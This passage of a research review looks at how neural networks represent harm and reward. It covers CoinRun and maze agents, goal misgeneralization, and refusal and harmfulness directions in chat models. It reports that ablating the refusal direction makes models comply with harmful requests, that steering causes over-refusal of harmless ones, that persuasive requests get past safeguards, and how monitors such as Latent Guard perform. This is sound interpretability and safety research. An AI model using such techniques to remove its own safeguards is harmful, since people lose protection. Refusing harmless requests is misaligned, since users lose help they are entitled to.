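The size of the push matters too. Adding a vector of length 10 is a modest change to activations of length 50 and an enormous one to activations of length 5. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the activations' own length,

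$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, \hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and tries values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A push that is too strong takes the activations outside their normal range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the result as a general loss of ability that grows with the distance from that range. An agent steered that far might stop pursuing its goal because it can no longer do anything well, so researchers should also test an unrelated skill.

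### One scale may be enough

To choose between a large risky reward and a small safe one, an agent has to compare them, and a single scale makes the comparison easy. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) calls a shared scale for options of different kinds a common currency. A common currency seems more plausible for a trained network than for a brain, because the training signal is already one number and values along a direction in activation space can be negative, while a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

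The most direct support for a single shared axis comes from the maze experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han and colleagues, 2026). They trained language models in a maze where some emoji were rewarded and others punished, then extracted a direction for each outcome. The two directions were nearly opposite, and steering with them had opposite effects. The main comparison measured each outcome against all the others, which could give a cosine of −0.8 even if there were two separate channels. But the directions were still opposed when each outcome was measured against neutral outcomes alone.

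Trade-offs in behaviour can't show whether a network represents good and bad as one quantity or two. Carruthers prefers to speak of a common scale instead of a common currency, because two separate quantities can be directly comparable, like the weights in two pans of a balance. An agent could therefore have one quantity for good and another for bad and still weigh them against each other. Williams makes a related point that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can summarise them by giving every option a number, even if the agent computes no such number. To show that a network does compute one, experimenters have to find the number inside the network and change its choices by changing that number.

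Williams reports that, in a recent partial test, Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracked how much a language model preferred each task. Steering along this direction changed the model's choices as predicted, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it was at most part of the mechanism. Steering had no effect in a larger model.

For agents with a critic, the neutral-baseline test belongs in the critic's earlier layers. The critic outputs one number, so its last step has to combine good and bad. A single axis would appear there even if the earlier layers represented the two separately.

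A third possibility is that the same units in a network contribute to both good and bad evaluations, in ways that change with the situation. The brain may work this way. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes an analysis of many imaging studies that compared a single system running from bad to good, two independent systems, and a flexible set of regions that takes part in both kinds of evaluation. The evidence favoured the flexible set, although arousal might explain some of the overlap. If a network is similar, the cosine would vary from one set of inputs to another, so an average over all of them could mislead.

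### The affective-taxis proposal

Sennesh and Ramstead also propose a single signed signal, but theirs measures whether things are getting better or worse. Taxis is movement guided by a gradient, as when a worm crawls towards a smell. In their account, an animal moves through a landscape of things that attract and repel it, weighted by its current needs. Valence is the slope of that landscape in the direction the animal is moving:

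$$r = \nabla \log \gamma \cdot v = \lVert \nabla \log \gamma \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the density of attractants, $v$ is the animal's velocity and $\theta$ is the angle between its path and the steepest way up. If the slope is 2 and the speed is 1, the signal is +2 straight uphill, 0 across the slope and −2 straight downhill. Separate sensors might detect food and poison, but both would feed this one number.

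An agent next to lava but moving away from it would have positive valence despite being in a bad place. Researchers could test for a valence signal by keeping the agent's position fixed and varying its last move. A signal that depends only on position is ordinary value, while one that follows the direction of movement would fit the proposal. The latter could also be a prediction error, which is positive whenever the agent moves somewhere better than expected.

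The logarithm can distinguish the two. Going from 1 to 2 units of attractant produces the same signal as going from 10 to 20. If value is proportional to the amount of attractant, an unexpected change from 10 to 20 should give a prediction error ten times as large as an unexpected change from 1 to 2.

The proposal may not fully apply to trained agents. Sennesh and Ramstead chose the worm *C. elegans* because it doesn't learn to associate events across time, so its behaviour reflects the current stimulus. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains an agent to act on what it expects later. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest building simulated worlds in which the reward is the slope itself, then comparing agents trained there by different methods.

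## Evidence from game-playing agents

In CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges spinning saws and moving enemies, jumps over lava, and collects a coin at the far right. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin, and there are no negative rewards. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed on every level by memorising routes.

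In 2020, researchers trained a small network on CoinRun for about two billion steps, until it failed only one level in 200. They then looked for the objects it had learned to detect. The network receives one picture at a time and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of value. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is close to the probability that the agent will finish the level.

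### Hazard detectors in CoinRun

The researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations of an earlier layer. Write $A(x)$ for the layer's activations on picture $x$, and $F$ for everything the network computes after that layer, so that the value is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attributions are

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x),$$

where $\nabla F$ lists how sensitive the value is to each activation and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In practice, the researchers scaled the whole layer up towards its actual activations in ten steps, averaged the sensitivities over those steps, and multiplied each average by the size of the activation. The attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if the layer were silent.

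For example, suppose the value is 0.90 + 0.03 × coin − 0.05 × saw, with a coin activation of 1 and a saw activation of 2. The coin's attribution is +0.03, the saw's is −0.10, and the value is 0.83.

The researchers grouped these attributions into a few directions and labelled each by the pictures that activated it most. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers (the layers that scan the picture for patterns), they found separate directions for coins, saws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value, and hazards usually lowered it. Two of the network's errors fit this pattern. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which resembled a coin, raised the value from 95 to 98 percent for one step. In the other, the agent's crouching figure activated the saw direction, and the value fell from 94 to 85 percent.

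A negative attribution doesn't always mean the network treats something as bad. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the sight of the end should raise the value by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall has a negative attribution even though it shows that the agent has nearly finished. The researchers suspected that such correlations explained why the saw direction sometimes raised the value at one spot and lowered it at the next.

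Separate directions for coins and saws don't rule out a single scale of value, because the activations in this layer can't go below zero.

### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To check the labels, the researchers edited the network's weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen direction. This permanently ablates the direction. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure.

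| Agent | Failed on a saw | Failed on a left-moving enemy | Failed on a right-moving enemy | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly affected the hazard it targeted. The rise in failures on right-moving enemies in the third row may just be because enemies can turn round. But the saw edit was incomplete. It caused only about 39 percent of the extra failures that invisible saws did, and repeating the procedure couldn't raise this much beyond half without damaging other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

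The table shows a double dissociation between saws and enemies. If this layer had a single danger detector for all hazards, removing it would have made the agent worse at avoiding both. A shared danger signal could still exist later in the network, where the researchers found mixtures of features they couldn't decipher.

The result shows only half of a double dissociation between avoidance and pursuit. The agent that couldn't detect saws still finished 87 percent of its levels, so it could pursue its goal without that hazard detector. But the researchers didn't remove the coin direction and check whether the agent still avoided hazards.

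CoinRun provides good evidence of separate detectors but leaves open whether the network evaluates harm separately. The critic's value estimates guide the policy only during training and play no part in choosing moves afterward. The edited layer feeds both the policy and the critic, so the edit removed information about the saw from both. The policy could have learned to respond to a saw directly with a jump, while the critic separately learned that saws make success less likely.

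Even the detectors depended on how the agent was trained. The researchers trained other networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged what share of each network's features they could interpret. The average rose from 20 percent with 100 levels to 84 percent with 100,000. With 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The judgements were subjective, and the raters weren't fully blind to the number of training levels. Still, an agent trained on a few fixed grids could avoid lava perfectly without having a lava detector.

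### Dodging hazards while ignoring the coin

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right and seeking the coin lead to the same place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The 2020 agent does the same when the coin is moved.

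Agents that run right collect some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on how to fix this failure, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. It suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck rather than from pursuing the coin.

The agents were still able to pursue a goal, which was the right-hand end of the level, where they had always found a reward. So this isn't a case of avoidance surviving while pursuit breaks down, though it may look like one. A network with one scale of value could behave the same way if it estimated the chance of reaching the end and lowered the estimate whenever a saw was in the way.

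The split probably reflects which objects moved during training. Saws and enemies appeared in different places, so the agents had to detect them, whereas an agent could find the coin without recognising it. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. If this explanation is right, an agent trained with fixed saws and moving coins should chase coins but run into any saw that had changed place.

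These agents also make the missing half of the double dissociation harder to find. Removing the coin direction from the 2020 network might not have stopped it from running to the end of every level, since it didn't need the coin to get there. To stop it, an experimenter would have to remove whatever makes the agent move right.

Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent's actions can conflict with its own value estimates. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made it possible for the agent to walk through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right, and it passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

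The same could happen with hazards. A critic's value estimate might fall for one reason when the agent nears lava, while the policy steers away for another, so changes in the estimate are poor evidence of why the agent avoids hazards.

### Separate goals in the maze

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied also had two possible goals. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

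Besides the eleven channels that track the cheese, Mini and colleagues tested two steering directions. They made a cheese vector by taking the network's activations on a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations on the same maze without it. They made a corner vector by comparing mazes whose open paths reached different heights in the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had no effect. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared and did not interfere with each other.

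The network's pursuit of cheese and its pursuit of the corner are therefore at least partly independent. This shows slightly more than the existence of separate detectors, because the experimenters could weaken one tendency while strengthening the other. In both cases, though, the agent is moving towards something rather than avoiding harm.

The cheese vector also shows why subtracting a goal direction doesn't create an aversion. It runs from "no cheese" to "cheese", and subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. An agent that can't detect the cheese has no reason to approach or avoid it.

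### Shared channels in Heist

Dedicated goal channels may be specific to games with a single object to find. In Heist, another maze game, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks, and then reaches a gem. Researchers trained a small network on Heist and found that it used the same channels for the three keys and the gem.

To compare the objects, they put one at the end of a T-shaped maze and recorded the activations as the agent walked towards it. At every step they also swapped in each of the other objects, keeping everything else the same. In each channel, the average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object, but at a different level for each. For example, a channel might average 2 with the blue key and 3 with the green one throughout the walk. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged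 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one.

If the activation level indicates the agent's target, changing it should change the target. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a different object in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. Without this change, the agent went for the blue key 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 in the later layer made it go for the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52 percent of the time. In an earlier layer, adding 0.30 made it go for the red key 75 percent of the time. The agent could still find its way around, but the researchers couldn't predict which number would lead to which object. Shifting the activations may work by imitating a later stage of the game, when activations are normally less negative, so the results don't prove that the network ordinarily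 chooses its target this way.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders to check whether the shared channels contained separate features. The autoencoders preserved nearly all of the agent's performance but did not produce a dedicated feature for each object. Setting a single feature to different values sent the agent to different objects, just as with the original channels. Most of these interventions needed values outside the normal range, so they are weaker evidence than the recordings.

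In the network's first layer, individual channels could identify particular objects with over 90 percent accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The next layers combined this information into shared channels. A network trained with lava and a goal could merge its detectors for them in the same way, so a researcher would need to look beyond the first layer.

### Why repulsion from a region isn't aversion

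In Heist, strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. As the agent collected each object, activations around the object's location rose towards zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end. The sign of an activation therefore does not show whether the network treats a place as good or bad.

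The researchers tested this by setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the arms with zeroed activations when the researchers shuffled the objects. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect. Unlike the large offsets, zero is within the normal range for these channels, so this test is the best causal evidence in the study.

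The effect the researchers called repulsion is more likely a loss of attraction. Suppose the agent scores each arm and goes to the one with the highest score, and all four arms start at 1. If the edit removes the attraction of three arms, the scores become 0, 0, 0 and 1. If it makes those arms aversive, they become −1, −1, −1 and 1. The agent goes to the fourth arm in both cases.

A better test would put an edited region on the shortest path to a key and leave a longer way round. An agent that is just not attracted to the region should walk straight through it, while one that is repelled by it should take the detour, at least if the detour is short enough. An experiment with lava would have the same ambiguity, since an agent can stay away from a square only because it is more attracted to another.

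### Targets and obstacles in Sokoban plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Two studies in 2025 examined networks that have memory and perform several rounds of computation before each move, and found that these networks form plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict what the agent would do at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe's possible outputs were the four directions and "never", for squares where the agent wouldn't do this again.

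The probes' directions could also steer the agent. In levels with a short path and a long one, Bush and colleagues added the "never" direction along the short path and a movement direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. The same method made it push a box along a longer route in 56 to 81 percent of cases, while random directions worked at most 34 percent of the time on average. Leaving out the "never" direction reduced success much more for the agent's own path than for the box routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path partly by avoiding certain squares.

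The nearest thing to an avoidance code in these studies is "never", which is a prediction that the agent will not enter a square, not an evaluation of the square. It applies to walls, dead ends and harmless squares that the agent has no reason to visit, and it would also apply to lava in a grid that contained it. To test whether the network represents lava as bad, a researcher would have to compare lava with safe squares that the agent was equally unlikely to enter.

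The agent also avoids serious mistakes by planning how to reach a good outcome, which suggests that it doesn't need a separate danger signal. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent starts beside a box, and pushing that box onto the nearest target blocks the only way into a corridor with another box and target at its far end. At first the agent often plans to make that push. Its plan for reaching the far box then extends backwards along the corridor to the entrance, and the agent changes its plan for the first box. This takes more time in longer corridors. The agent solved at least half the levels without any extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps of standing still to do so when it was fourteen squares long.

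*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes more of the mechanism. In the network it studies, particular channels represent directions of movement. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one or a few squares at a time. Obstacles put negative values into the same channels, and these spread back along a path until they cancel it. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent.

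Taufeeque and colleagues liken these activations to an internal value function, since targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones. This scheme is closer to single-axis coding than to two-channel coding. If a path leads towards a target but runs into a wall, the two contributions cancel, and the network needn't record separately how promising and how blocked the path was.

The comparison with value is limited, because the activations don't fall as a path gets longer, even though each step in Sokoban reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent prefers shorter paths because they connect first. Walls are also impassable rather than harmful. A network could treat moves it can't make differently from moves it shouldn't make, and Sokoban offers little opportunity to test this.

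The network contains mutual inhibition, but it is between different ways of reaching a target, not between reward and punishment. When two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only the stronger one is left. Cutting the connections between these channels leaves both routes active.

Bush and colleagues also briefly examined an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man. The game would be well suited to a proper test because the same object switches from something to avoid to something to pursue. Ghosts chase the agent and can end the episode, but after the agent eats a power pill, they are worth 5 points each for the next twenty turns. The preliminary probes predicted which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, and its plans often led to pills or edible ghosts. Bush and colleagues didn't test for a danger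 signal. A researcher could do so by comparing the activations for the same ghost in the same place before and after the pill, and checking whether the change resembles the one caused by some other danger.

### What reward alone teaches a network

These games show what some networks learned, but not whether training on reward reliably produces a particular representation. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studied this with tasks simple enough to calculate the best possible result. The agent sees a string of symbols, some of which it chooses, and at the end receives a reward of 1 or 0 that depends on a hidden state. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if the final count is even.

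In most of the experiments, the agent had a one-half probability of choosing each symbol, and the remaining symbols were random. In the even-or-odd task, the best strategy succeeds 75 percent of the time, because the agent can always succeed when it chooses the last symbol and succeeds half the time when it doesn't. Random play succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is 67 percent of the best result. Allchin measured each agent's reward against the best possible, and separately trained a probe to read the hidden state from the network.

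The networks were large enough to represent the state, since they learned it perfectly when trained directly to predict it, but they often failed to learn it when trained on reward. The failures were concentrated in permutation automata, tasks in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The even-or-odd task is one, because a 1 always swaps the two states and a 0 leaves both unchanged. The agent therefore has to keep track of the state through the whole sequence. If the reward depended only on the last symbol, the agent could forget everything before it.

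Allchin tested 153 new tasks. The probe failed to recover the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 other tasks. A probe failed if its improvement over always guessing the most common state was less than half of what a perfect probe would achieve.

A possible reason is that random symbols hide the effect of early choices. One random symbol late in the string makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices don't respond to earlier symbols, the learning signal for an early choice shrinks by at least a constant factor with each later step. In the even-or-odd task, its upper bound is proportional to $c^s$, where $c$ is the probability that the agent controls a step and $s$ is the number of steps remaining. With $c = 0.5$ and four steps left, $c^s$ is one sixteenth. The argument doesn't cover agents whose later choices do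 respond to earlier symbols, so Allchin offers it only as a candidate explanation.

The training method also mattered. On a task that involved counting in threes, an agent trained with a weak method reached only 51 percent of the best reward and hardly learned the state. With five times as much training, it reached 95 percent, and the probe could decode the state well. On the even-or-odd task, the extra training made no difference.

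These results don't bear directly on whether networks evaluate harm separately, because the hidden state isn't a measure of good or bad. They do suggest which harms a network is likely to represent. In CoinRun, the saw is visible and hitting it ends the episode at once, so training on the reward clearly favors detecting saws. A network might barely represent a harm that depends on something the agent did long before, with many chance events in between, even if that harm lowers the reward.

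Agents rarely earned a high reward without representing the state. Among the 106 that failed to represent it, the median agent got 48 percent of the best possible reward, and only two got 85 percent or more. In this setting, an agent that does well has usually learned to represent the information its task requires. But maximizing a single total reward may not require representing the amounts of good and bad separately.

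In 21 tasks, the state could be decoded with the probe, but the agent still did badly. In one such task, Allchin edited the activations along the direction for the state and checked whether the agent's move changed as it should. The move changed correctly in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random edits of the same size. The policy seemed to use the state information in some runs, with no sign that it did in others.

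Allchin's method could be adapted to an agent that has to reach a goal and avoid lava. In a small grid, a researcher can calculate exactly how much reward and how much harm to expect from every square under the agent's own policy. Training a second network directly on those two numbers would show whether the architecture can represent them separately. The researcher could then probe the ordinary agent, which is trained only on the total, to see whether it also represents them separately, and edit any representations the probes find to see whether the agent uses them.

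## Recognising harm and refusing in language models

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found that a single direction in each model's activations largely governed whether it refused. The models rarely refused harmful requests when they removed the direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

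On this evidence, the direction could represent either harm or refusal. Many researchers took it to represent harm, and some used it to predict whether a request was harmful. Arditi and colleagues had found the direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. But chat models refuse nearly all harmful instructions and accept nearly all harmless ones, so this comparison can't distinguish harm from refusal. In the yoga example, the model's output gave danger as the reason for refusing, but a model that has begun to refuse may mention danger simply because refusals usually do.

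In the opponent models, a direction for harm could be part of an avoidance signal, while a direction for refusing would be closer to a command to hold back.

### Two positions in the prompt

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a separate list of activations for every token. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens follow the user's instruction to mark its end. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, markers included. The model has already read the entire instruction at the first position, so a difference between the two must come from further processing.

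To separate harm from refusal, the researchers collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether the activations for these instructions were closer to those for harmful instructions the model had refused or to those for harmless ones it had accepted.

| Unusual case | Nearer group at the end of the instruction | Nearer group at the end of the prompt |
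|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also looked at neighbouring tokens and found that activations clustered by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

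They acknowledge a weakness in the right-hand column. Grouping alone can't rule out that the activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, and that the model misclassifies these requests. If the model misclassified a harmful request as harmless, the request would lie among the harmless ones, and the model would accept it for that reason.

They therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of only about 0.1. But adding either one to a harmless instruction made the models refuse, so refusal rates couldn't show what each direction represented.

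### The reply-inversion test

The solution was a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. The experimenters added a question to each request: could it cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word that usually begins an agreement, and a harmless one for a word that usually begins a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

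| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as we would expect if it represents harm. The cake request is weak evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, because a direction with no effect would also leave the "No" in place. The bomb request is stronger evidence, because a direction representing harm should make the model more confident in "Certainly", but the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

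A reader of the paper's online summary objected that answering "No" isn't declining. A model that truly refused would not answer the question at all, so the experiment might show that the refusal direction fails to produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. They thought it worked fairly shallowly, by prompting words that mean refusal in the context. If the prompt didn't demand one of two answers, they expected some replies to ignore the question and decline, and others to still amount to "No".

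The objection applies more to the label than to the result, because one direction changes the model's answer about harm and the other pushes it towards "No" whether or not that is correct. It is still unclear whether these models represent declining to answer as more than a tendency to produce certain words.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of refusal

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. Similarly, *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) probes for many subtypes of harm and finds that their directions span a shared subspace with one dominant direction. Steering along that direction alone nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness.

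The network trained on CoinRun had separate detectors for saws and enemies. A language model may likewise detect weapons requests and harassment in partly different ways, then respond to both with much the same refusal.

Refusals look less uniform when they include those unrelated to danger. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted refusal directions for eleven categories of request. Some categories were harmful, while others were too vague to answer, needed abilities that the model lacks, or assumed that it has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Ten of the eleven directions used the same benign prompts as their baseline, which can raise the cosines, so the directions may be even less alike than they appear.

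Although the eleven directions differ geometrically, steering along any of them had almost the same effect. In Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of the requests that called for refusal and at least 93 percent of benign requests. The style of refusal differed. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. With refusal rates this close to the maximum, some of the similarity may be a ceiling effect, although Joad and colleagues report the same general trade-off at lower steering strengths.

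Sparse autoencoders gave a possible explanation. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were specific to particular styles or topics. But the core doesn't account for every refusal. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

A model that declines because it can't see an image isn't avoiding harm. If it uses some of the same features to refuse bomb-making requests, those features more likely represent withholding an answer than the harm in giving one. The labels for the shared features are ambiguous on this point, because several looked related to harm in one dataset and to the model's limits in another.

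### Using the harm signal as a monitor

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it fails to refuse, developers could use that signal to catch the request. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that does this, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activations lie closest to. On persuasive requests that had got past Qwen2's safeguards, they report 75 percent accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, and it kept working after further training had made a model accept harmful instructions.

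The chat model had failed to refuse every one of those persuasive requests, so the test couldn't show whether Latent Guard catches more than a model's ordinary refusals do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes this comparison at a matched rate of false alarms. Reading activations at the end of the instruction, Latent Guard caught 22.5 percent, about ten points less than the models' own refusals did. A linear probe at the same position caught 27.6 percent, also less than refusals. At the end of the prompt, Latent Guard caught 43.9 percent, about seven points more than refusals. Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5 percent.

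Harmful requests were therefore easier to detect at the position that groups requests by refusal. Harm and refusal may still be represented separately, because a distinct harm signal can be too noisy to improve detection. But the result weakens the practical case for monitoring the supposedly purer harm signal. A monitor at the end of the prompt may do better because it can use information about both harm and the model's tendency to refuse.

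### From recognition to refusal

Several studies from 2026 find that models recognise harm before they form a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model separates harmful from harmless requests most clearly at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 by layer 18. This change is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. This could explain why the model detected harm in every language tested but refused more reliably in some than in others.

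Some models pass their activations through the same block of layers several times, so researchers can measure how far each ability has developed after each pass, or loop. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compares harm detection with the refusal gap, a measure of refusal behaviour. After one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking had 96 percent of its full harm detection but only 16 percent of its full refusal gap. After two loops, harm detection had reached its full level and the refusal gap had reached 78 percent.

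A model can also recognise harmful requests but almost never refuse them. Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model with only light safety training, rarely refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe at the model's best-performing layer separated harmful from benign requests perfectly, yet amplifying the refusal direction never produced a coherent refusal. The perfect score may not reflect recognition of harm, because Wang and colleagues showed that such probes can learn phrasing and trigger words.

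The separation also appears in other settings. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that, in conversations with several turns, directions from the end of the instruction usually separate harmful from harmless requests better than directions from the end of the prompt. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmfulness remains readable when a model uses software tools, even though its refusals change.

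In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim. They propose a recognition axis for harm and an execution axis for refusal, and report a double dissociation between them. They tested recognition by steering three models along the recognition axis on 100 prompts that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to silence someone. They tested execution by steering along the execution axis on harmless requests from two datasets, none of which the models had refused before steering.

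| Model | Prompts read in a harmful sense after steering along the recognition axis | Share of those readings that led to refusal | Harmless requests refused after steering along the execution axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% and 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% and 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% and 28% |

Only Llama seems to recognise harm without refusing. Mistral and Qwen refused more than nine times in ten when they interpreted a prompt as harmful. But half of the prompts given to Llama were requests for stories or descriptions, and steering mostly made that writing darker. A dark scene doesn't necessarily break any rule, so Llama may have had nothing to refuse. In the published examples where the prompt was a request for instructions, Llama refused.

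These results fit a chain in which recognising harm leads to refusal. Wu and colleagues also found that even a very strong recognition signal produced no refusals when the components involved in refusing were disabled. In such a chain, damage to refusal leaves recognition intact, but damage to recognition should impair both, so the pattern is only a single dissociation.

Wu and colleagues also find that the two axes are almost opposite in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, and about as unrelated as random directions in deep layers. Part of the early opposition may come from their method. The recognition axis is in effect the harmful-minus-harmless difference in a model that can't refuse. The execution axis is the same difference in the intact model, minus the first difference. If the two differences were unrelated and equally large, this subtraction alone would give a cosine of −0.71.

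*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same Llama model using simpler directions and finds no such opposition. It reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most closely aligned around layer 12 of 32, then diverge in later layers. The two studies agree only that the directions are nearly independent late in the network.

### How refusal training shapes the separation

Recognition and refusal may be separate because models learn them at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) could check this in OLMo-3-7B because its developers released copies from many stages of training. One measure was a moral subspace, a set of three directions that distinguish moral from neutral texts. It formed during pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text. Later training rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, and then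 left it unchanged.

The refusal direction, by contrast, seems to have formed mostly when developers trained the model to be an assistant. Its cosine similarity with the closest equivalent at the end of pretraining was 0.155, which is above chance but far from a match.

Reblitz-Richardson then tested which information refusal depends on by swapping activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. The swaps started with a single harm direction and expanded to the whole moral subspace. Larger swaps had more effect on the model's moral judgements, but they affected refusal no more than swapping the harm direction alone. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

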